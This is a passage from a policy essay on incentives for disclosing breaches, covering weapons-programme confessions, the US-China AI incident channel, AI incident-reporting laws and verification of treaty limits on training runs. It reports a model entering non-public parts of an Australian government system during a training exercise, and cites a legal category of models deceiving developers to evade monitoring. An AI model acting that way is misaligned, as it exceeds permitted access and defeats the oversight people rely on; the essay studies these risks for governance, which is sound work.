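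The timing of the admissions suggests that mild treatment was not the main reason for them. In each case, the government made its admission when others had learned more or were about to. The IAEA was no gentler with South Korea in 2004 than it had been in 2002, but it had better samples and was about to gain more access. Libya had just seen the United States invade another country over suspected weapons. South Africa confessed while inspectors were still at work in Iraq, although their presence there was one of its reasons for waiting.

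States have hidden weapons programs both when they faced little punishment and when they faced a lot. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons while it belonged to a convention that carried almost no penalties, and Iraq hid its own from inspectors backed by sanctions and air power.

The other explanation, that states confess once the programme is over, fits better, though not perfectly. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of the IAEA's work in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and North Korea, observes that in the first three the agency mainly had to verify that a weapons programme was gone. North Korea still had one to protect. But Iraq kept lying about weapons it had already destroyed, so the end of a programme does not guarantee a confession. "Nearly exposed" is also vague and easy to apply in hindsight to any government that confessed.

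The disclosure condition suggests how the two explanations fit together. Suppose that Norvia has ended a secret programme, so G, its gain from further secrecy, is zero. The help it would get by confessing is worth 1, rivals would learn nothing useful, and the penalty is 3 whether Norvia confesses or is found out. If p is the chance of detection, confessing is worth −2 and silence −3p, so Norvia confesses only if p is at least two in three. If the penalty for confessing falls to 1, confessing is worth zero, and Norvia does at least as well by confessing however unlikely detection is. Abolishing the penalty both for states that confess and for those that are caught would also work, because confessing would be worth 1 and silence nothing.

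If the programme were still running and could bring a gain of 100, as in the earlier AI example, Norvia would hide it unless detection was almost certain, even if confessing carried no penalty.

Mild treatment can therefore lead a government to confess sooner to finished work, as it might have done in South Africa, but it has very little effect on a government that still wants what it is hiding. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the table has only eight cases, but in none of them did a government give up a secret programme that was going well because it expected lenient reviewers.

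A change of leadership seems to help too. Yeltsin admitted to a programme inherited from the Soviet Union. In 1992, Romania's new government asked the IAEA to inspect secret plutonium work done under Nicolae Ceaușescu, who was overthrown in 1989. The governments that replaced Gaddafi and Assad had the same opportunity. New leaders may not want the weapons, and they can blame their predecessors for them. De Klerk is only a partial example, because he had known about the bombs as a minister.

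### The cases nobody knows about

Successful concealment leaves no record. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, quotes the American analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

The cases in the table cannot show how often governments with secret weapons admit to them. Four were chosen as admissions and four as concealment, and nobody knows how many other programmes stayed hidden. If there were twelve, the true share of admissions would be four in twenty, not four in eight.

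The known cases help show the conditions under which governments confess, but they leave out programmes that were never found, which outsiders probably had little chance of finding. They therefore tend to understate how many governments stay silent when detection is unlikely. Gaddafi's remaining chemical weapons would probably still be missing from the record if his government had survived.

Some honest reports may also be missing from the public record. The Senate hearing about the Soviet launchers was secret until November 1979. Kelley describes informal "transparency visits" in which the IAEA and a government settle awkward questions privately, sometimes even when the agency can establish a violation. Outsiders would not know about any other confessions made during such visits, which would be some of the best evidence for facilitative review.

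Researchers can partly avoid both problems when a government falls and outsiders gain access to its files, sites and officials. They no longer have to rely on what the old government chose to admit or what inspectors found. In Iraq, the search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the government's last denials had been broadly true.

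## What AI failures and breaches are being reported now?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so no government has had a breach to admit. Nearly all the AI reports that governments and companies file, or plan to file, are either incident reports or general descriptions of how a company manages risk. The closest things to breach reports come from companies that failed to follow their own safety rules.

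### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China went more than two years without official talks on AI. The last talks were in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments named the talks and added a way to warn each other of incidents.

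China and the United States described the agreement in separate statements. China's list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the channel was for "SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list mentions no such agreement.

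Trump uses the new term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, so the two texts may cover the same systems. But an official who read "AI" and "super intelligence" literally could decide to report an accident with an ordinary model under one text but not the other. The governments also stressed different purposes. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a November speech that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet).

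The only deadline for reporting an AI incident that the U.S. or Chinese government has mentioned in public is "promptly." In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements still did not set a threshold, name who would staff the channel or say what should happen after an alert. Neither government has announced a penalty for staying silent or any help for a country that gives a warning.

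A government's reason to use the channel therefore has to come from the incident itself. Suppose that one of Norvia's AI systems breaks into a power company in Sudria during a training exercise. If Norvia keeps quiet, there is a 30 per cent chance that Sudria will find the intrusion, take it for an attack and retaliate, which would do Norvia 20 units of harm. A warning would do Norvia 3 units of harm, because it reveals what the system can do. If Sudria believes the warning, the chance of retaliation falls to 5 per cent. This reduces the expected harm from retaliation by 5 units, more than the 3 from warning, so Norvia gives the warning. If Sudria half believes it and the chance falls only to 20 per cent, the reduction is 2 units and Norvia keeps quiet.

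The missing details matter because, as Christopher LaRoche argues in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A warning is more believable if both sides have agreed beforehand what it should contain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, so that a government would have less to lose by giving a warning. The two governments could also promise to keep warnings secret, as Washington and Moscow did with their discussions of missile launchers in the 1970s.

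### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The pledge is broader than the one President Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

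China's account is less specific. The official Chinese report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), states that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. It does not mention a military pledge or the incident channel, or record whether the November exchange had taken place. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

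If both governments stand by Bessent's version, this is the closest they have come to a limit on AI that one of them could break. Yet they have announced no duty to report a breach, and outsiders would struggle to detect one. A country hit by a missile cannot tell from the wreckage whether an officer approved the launch, and the government responsible could claim that one had. An honest report would have to come from a government that had little fear of exposure and whose military action had already damaged its relations with the other side.

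The wider US-China relationship also gives both countries reasons to withhold reports of AI failures. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent described some Chinese AI models as "dangerous" tools of cyberattack. Trump told the summit that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A frank account of an AI accident could give a rival grounds for further restrictions. The two sides have kept talking despite these disputes, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two countries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

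### What companies must tell governments

The US government can warn China only about AI incidents it knows of, and private companies run the leading American systems. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. That access could reveal dangers in advance, but the scheme would not require developers to report what goes wrong later. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do require such reports.

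| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
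| Maximum fine for silence | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that may miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

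- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

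Only the last item covers near misses. A company that lost control of a model for a day and recovered it before anyone was harmed might have nothing to report. In aviation, by contrast, most of the reports regulators learn from are about errors that hurt nobody. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

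Under the law, reporting an incident does not itself bring a penalty, but a large developer that fails to report one can be fined up to $1 million. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so this difference in penalties is small, at less than 0.2 per cent of a developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents but face no fine under the law if they fail to.

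Suppose a company with revenue of $10 billion sees a one-in-ten chance that an unreported incident will come to light. Its expected fine for silence is at most $100,000 in California, but could be as high as $30 million under EU law. If reporting would cost the company $5 million in lost business, the Californian fine would give it little reason to report.

California makes reporting less risky for companies by keeping their reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify companies. Until then, outsiders cannot count the reports. Members of the public can also submit reports to the office, which makes it somewhat riskier for a company to stay silent.

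A company risks more if its report reveals a breach. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can be fined up to $1 million if they don't. The law specifies no reduction in the fine for companies that report their own breaches. If a model causes harm because a company skipped one of its own tests, an honest incident report could therefore help the state's attorney general bring a case.

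New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. The attorney general will be able to sue over false statements. The duties begin in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how the Act affects honest disclosure.

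The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act.

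For the first year, the EU came close to a non-punitive system. The Commission said that if signatories to the code did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply. The Commission gained the power to issue fines under these rules on 2 August 2026, including for misleading answers to its requests for information. When it sets a fine, it must take account of commitments the company made under the code.

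The change in August 2026 could help test whether fines discourage candour. If companies reported fewer incidents afterwards, fear of punishment might be the reason, but so might better safety or chance. Outsiders could see a drop only if the AI Office published the number of reports, because the reports themselves are confidential. The Office would learn more by comparing the reports with incidents it found out about in other ways.

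### Voluntary reports on company practice

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large industrial democracies began in 2023, asks companies to describe their precautions. Its reporting framework, launched in February 2025, has 39 questions on subjects such as how they test for risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages annual updates. Participation is voluntary, and companies that don't take part face no penalty.

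*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first reporting cycle. The OECD published 19 reports in May 2025, and the total had reached 24 by late November. Nine came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. To take part, companies had to be based in countries that belonged to the OECD or to certain related arrangements, which excluded companies based in China.

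The reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and several organisations marked multiple questions as "not applicable". Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Bogen and colleagues attribute this variety to the framework's flexibility, which made it easier for very different organisations to take part. Companies also told the OECD they were unsure whether to write about their organisation or specific systems.

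Large companies could still use the exercise to coordinate departments that managed different risks, and less experienced ones could use it to improve their procedures. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification because readers now mostly have to take a company's description on trust. In an earlier study, University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the participants and found objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

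Those objections are understandable in a voluntary system, because a company that expected a low score could stay out. But without some check, a company that ignores its safety procedures can submit the same description as one that follows them. The framework's questions cover how an organisation would handle an incident, so a company can answer them fully without admitting that it has had one.

### What companies have admitted

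OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. The company said it had no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes.

On those facts, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the incident under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and California's list of reportable incidents doesn't cover entering a restricted government system unless the model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The disclosure is therefore a modest sign of candour, though a weaker one if Australian officials would have found the intrusion anyway. The incident also shows a gap in the US-China agreement, because if the model had entered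 a Chinese government system, American officials would have had no published threshold for deciding whether to call Beijing.

Employees and outside evaluators can correct a company's account of itself, but only if staff feel free to talk. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the gravest risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a substantial danger or a violation of the law. The law does not name private evaluators among those recipients. An employee who wants to correct something the company has told an evaluator may therefore be safer going to a government office, which could be slower and less able to judge a technical point.

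In October 2024, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about testing and securing its models, and reported that it had sometimes fallen short of the letter of the requirements in the policy's first year. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to provisional tests. In some evaluations, it might have got slightly better performance from the model by using standard techniques, and a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk.

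The company admitted breaking rules, and outsiders would have had difficulty discovering most of what it disclosed. But it had written the rules itself, faced no legal penalty for breaking them, gained almost nothing from the delay and could expect some credit for openness. A government that had secretly trained a system beyond a treaty limit would lose far more by confessing.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that made the same kind of admission about its published framework now could be admitting a violation and risking a fine of up to $1 million. Companies made such admissions voluntarily before 2026, so researchers could check whether they become rarer or vaguer now that a penalty exists. Fewer admissions would be hard to interpret without outside audits, because companies might be taking more care to keep their promises or making more cautious ones.

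## What would make disclosure worthwhile under an AI agreement?

A treaty that limited AI development would need governments, as well as companies, to report their own breaches. Its negotiators could work on every term of the disclosure condition:

A − s − L ≥ (1 − p)G − pS.

The left side is the value of confessing and the right side is the value of silence.

| Design choice | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
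| Independent checks on chips and data centres | p | Find breaches before they pay off |
| A lower penalty for breaches reported by a deadline | s and S | Make confessing cheaper than getting caught |
| Loss of the forbidden gain, even after a confession | G | Stop governments from breaking the limit, confessing and keeping the results |
| Technical help | A | Give an honest government something in return |
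| Channels that reveal compliance and little else | L | Limit what rivals learn |

Three detailed proposals address parts of this list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries to check each other's AI work. Baker and colleagues arrange such checks in six layers, so that some can still work if others fail. Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

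### Finding a forbidden run in time

Baker and colleagues identify four ways a government can get a forbidden run past inspectors. It can describe the run falsely, describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule, leave it out of the records of a known data centre, or use a secret data centre. A sensible cheat will pick whichever method the inspectors are worst at catching, so p depends on the weakest check.

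In known data centres, inspectors can ask the operator to account for its chips' time. Suppose that Norvia has a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. On Scher and colleagues' estimates, a run at the treaty's limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent of that total. To rule out such a run, inspectors have to confirm how Norvia used at least 96 per cent of the time, partly by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. They would need to confirm an even larger share if Norvia could combine the unexplained hours of several data centres.

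Much of this technology does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research, though inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. They favour slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still answer users' questions but the groups cannot efficiently train a new model together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect raw evidence of chip use, which inspectors could compare with an operator's declarations. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

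Inspectors would also have to be quick. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in about 28 hours. The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so the run could be over before the government replied. Only continuous monitoring could catch a run that small. A run 100 times larger would occupy the same cluster for nearly four months, which would leave time to investigate.

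Secret clusters are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 12 days.

Insiders could expose what satellites miss, because large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. The draft treaty bans retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels contracts that forbid them to speak, and requires members to offer them and their families asylum. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds that spreading a secret run over many sites would take tens of thousands of machines, as well as technicians to visit them.

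A government could still watch its staff and block their messages. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to send all relevant employees on regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors control, so that it can't tell who talked. Even this might fail if the government confined the secret to a few loyal people, which will become easier as AI systems take over more of the work. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents designed to refuse orders that would breach a particular treaty. A government planning a secret run would have good reason to use agents without that restriction, so inspectors would have to check the agents too.

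Quick detection also makes cheating less valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two rivals and sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1. Suppose that winning an AI race is worth 2, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. If the rival notices a breach quickly, the cheater has about an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.8, which is less than complying. If slow detection raises the cheater's chance of winning to 90 per cent, cheating is worth 1.44, which is more than complying.

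A treaty can deter cheating without reliably preventing it. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Inspectors take 31 months on average to find a breach, which implies that cheating takes about a year to succeed. To cut the cheating country's chance of success to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to find breaches in four months on average. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that faster detection may cost so much that governments refuse to join.

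### Separating the compliance signal from secrets

Inspectors who ask how many chips a country has, how it connects them and what it used them for could also learn how fast it can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Daley wants treaty designers to separate evidence of compliance from secret information, a requirement he calls "filterability". He does not think it is enough to promise that inspectors will ignore what they happen to see. The technical body would state what each channel can reveal beyond compliance, test how much leaks, and limit how long anyone keeps the data. The inspected country would get records showing what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

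Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Rivals learn one fact if Norvia has to say whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ operations, but if they can choose a new threshold after each answer, 20 questions are enough to narrow the size of the run to about a millionth of the original range. The treaty therefore has to limit the questions rivals can ask as well as the answers.

Several proposals include such filters. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that both sides can inspect. These would take in a company's models and code and release only a "pass" or "fail". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI reviewer could read a laboratory's code and report only findings relevant to the treaty. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the reviewer saw all the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

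The ideal filter would be a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical procedure that convinces a checker that a claim about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores whether this could work for AI, but notes that earlier research found limits on quick checks of some computations, even when nothing needs to be kept private.

These filters protect a compliant country better than one that admits a violation. If Norvia reports that it broke the limit, rivals can infer from that compliance signal alone that it has a powerful new model or is close to one. A good channel can keep the training method secret, but it cannot reduce L to zero.

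The draft treaty does little to reduce L. Its technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China so that each can assess it independently. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more protective. Its agency keeps declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives all members enough information to judge for themselves. A government that confessed would still be exposed, but less so.

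Daley doubts that any filter can fully solve the problem, because intelligence agencies can combine a narrow answer with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. He describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying makes a country share less, and the gaps make its rivals suspicious, so they demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The two countries also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

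### What the proposals offer a government that confesses

Under the draft treaty, a member government that discovers a domestic training run above the limit must halt the run and report it, so failing to report it is a second violation. The run may resume only with the technical body's approval.

The draft doesn't reward a government for obeying this rule. If the treaty's executive council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. These options are the same whether the government confessed or inspectors caught it. The council could be more lenient after a confession, but a government deciding whether to confess could not count on that.

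None of the three proposals promises a government milder treatment if it admits a breach. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement outside their scope. So do Baker and colleagues, although they list possible responses, including sanctions and withdrawal of shared benefits. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says its proposed treaty would give "incentives and safe harbor" to researchers who report secret operations. This leniency toward individuals may help to expose a government, but it gives the government itself no reason to confess.

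Reporting a violation could even be dangerous under the draft. Any member may take protective actions, as a last resort, on credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence. The draft also presumes that an unauthorised training run above the limit is an attempt to do so, so a country that honestly reported one would give other members the evidence to justify an attack. Protective actions must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended. A safer rule would bar these actions from the start against any country that reported a run, halted it and let inspectors in.

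Under the draft, owners who declare their chips may keep them and go on running existing AI models in monitored data centres, and governments may pay compensation or subsidise the electricity. A country that stays outside the treaty gets no chips from member countries. These benefits give countries a reason to join and declare their hardware, but they do not increase if a government admits a forbidden run. To encourage such admissions, a treaty could offer experts to help contain a dangerous model, or guarantee that an honest country keeps its access to permitted AI. Countries would have to believe the guarantee, and *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing early promises to share AI's benefits among the main obstacles to such agreements.

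### If a company broke the limit on its own

Suppose a company in Norvia trains a model with three times the permitted computing power and does not declare it. Norvia's government learns of the run only when its regulator notices a discrepancy in the data centre's electricity records. The government must now decide whether to tell the treaty body.

All the values in this example are invented. Norvia's government had no plans for the model, so keeping it secret is worth only 2. Technical help is worth 1, and a filtered report lowers Norvia's payoff by 1. Inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of finding the run themselves. The full penalty is 50, but a leniency rule would cut it to 5 for a government that confesses.

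| Design | Value of disclosing | Value of hiding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 1.2 | Hide |
| Equal penalty of 50 | −50 | −18.8 | Hide |
| Leniency: 5 if disclosed, 50 if caught | −5 | −18.8 | Disclose |

Leniency works here because the government would lose little by giving up the model and a lot by joining the company's cover-up. The system without penalties narrowly fails to bring a confession, but would succeed if help were worth at least 2.2. The equal penalty does the most harm because it punishes the government for finding the breach.

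A report would also help show who was responsible. Baker and colleagues argue that a government should usually learn of violations on its territory before international inspectors do, so its failure to report one suggests it was involved. Norvia could offer its own immunity to the first employee, cloud provider or chip supplier to expose an illegal run, much as competition authorities do with cartels.

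Norvia's government might change its mind once it saw what the company had built. Under the leniency rule, it would do better to hide the model if secrecy were worth more than 25. By hiding the model, a government that had done nothing wrong would take over a forbidden project.

Norvia might also prefer to delay confessing. The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site after the council orders an inspection. If Norvia could still confess during those hours and receive a penalty of only 5, getting caught would be hardly worse than confessing at once. Silence would then be worth −0.8, and Norvia would keep quiet until the council ordered an inspection. The reduced penalty therefore has to expire before Norvia learns of an inspection. It should also expire a few days after the government discovers the run, similar to the deadlines that existing AI laws set for reporting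 incidents, though Norvia could lie about the date of discovery unless its regulator kept records that nobody could alter.

Leniency could also tempt a government to plan a breach and confess afterwards. It would have to delete the model, but its researchers would remember what had worked. If those lessons were worth 8, Norvia would come out 3 ahead by allowing the run, confessing and accepting the penalty of 5. A penalty between 8 and 18.8 would deter this plan and still leave Norvia better off confessing than hiding the breach. But the treaty body would have to guess what the lessons were worth, and it could easily guess too low.

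### If the government ordered the run

Now suppose that Norvia's government ordered the run because it hoped for a decisive strategic advantage. Success is worth 100, and Norvia would lose 10 by admitting the project, because rivals would learn how far it had got. Everything else stays the same, including the 40 per cent chance of detection.

| Design | Value of disclosing | Value of hiding | Better choice |
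|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −9 | 60 | Hide |
| Equal penalty of 50 | −59 | 40 | Hide |
| Leniency: 5 if disclosed, 50 if caught | −14 | 40 | Hide |

If the penalty were the same whether Norvia confessed or was caught, it would hide the run even if inspectors were certain to find it. With a lighter penalty for confessing, it would confess once the chance of detection reached 76 per cent. The treaty therefore needs both the lighter penalty and very good inspectors, who have to find the run before the model is finished and copied.

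Several moderate checks might add up to that. If three independent methods each had a 40 per cent chance of catching the run in time, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 78 per cent. Silence would then be worth −17.6, and Norvia would confess. The calculation fails if the methods share a weakness. For example, a government that can hide an entire data centre may defeat the cameras, power meters and chip counts together.

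Norvia would probably not have ordered the run if it had expected inspectors this good from the start. Leniency matters most for a government that began a project when detection was unlikely and now faces a higher risk of being caught. Detection could become more likely when inspectors install new equipment or when the treaty takes effect. The draft gives members 120 days to find and register their large chip clusters. It could also let them declare secret projects during that period without penalty, provided they stopped the projects.

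A government that ordered a training run may claim that a company acted alone, as South Korea said of its scientists. If the treaty offered leniency only to governments that hadn't known about the run, inspectors would have to disprove the claim, which could take years. It would be simpler to offer every government the same terms and require it to halt the run, delete the model and let inspectors interview the staff.

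Norvia could also confess to a minor violation to help hide a major one. Suppose that it reports the company's run and loses 5 by doing so, but the report persuades inspectors to relax, and their chance of finding the government's own project falls from 78 to 40 per cent. The value of hiding that project then rises from −17.6 to 40, a gain far larger than the 5 lost by reporting.

A confession should therefore bring more inspections, and the discount should cover only what the government disclosed. Baker and colleagues suggest steps for suspicious cases, ranging from requests for clarification and closer investigation to a temporary shutdown of the country's AI clusters. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a country cannot get away with a serious breach by splitting it into many ambiguous ones. More inspections would expose more of an honest government's secrets, but in the example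 where the company acted alone, Norvia would still confess if the harm from disclosure rose from 1 to 14.

### Penalties that the violator can veto

These calculations assume that somebody will impose the penalty of 50. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China are at first the only members of the executive council, which acts only when they agree. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself or an inspection on its own territory. A government that faces no penalty from the council gains nothing from leniency. In the example of the company that acted alone, the first row of the table would apply to a government with a veto, and it would keep quiet.

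The earlier draft has a council of 15 members that decides most questions by majority vote. A great power might refuse to join on those terms. Under either version, a great power would still have to fear that its rival could impose sanctions or take protective actions on its own. That threat may be stronger than anything a council could order, but it is less predictable, and a government will not disclose a shortfall in return for a lighter penalty that its rival has never promised.

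The two powers could agree in advance on the consequences of a breach. Daley suggests graduated responses, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. These could take effect automatically once the technical body confirmed a breach, unless both governments voted to stop them. A timely confession could reduce them by a fixed amount. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic way to discourage countries from leaving the treaty: American and Chinese officials would install switches that let either side permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Such a switch could also stop a forbidden run without a council vote. It would work only on clusters that the other side knew about, and each government would have to trust its rival not to use it without cause.
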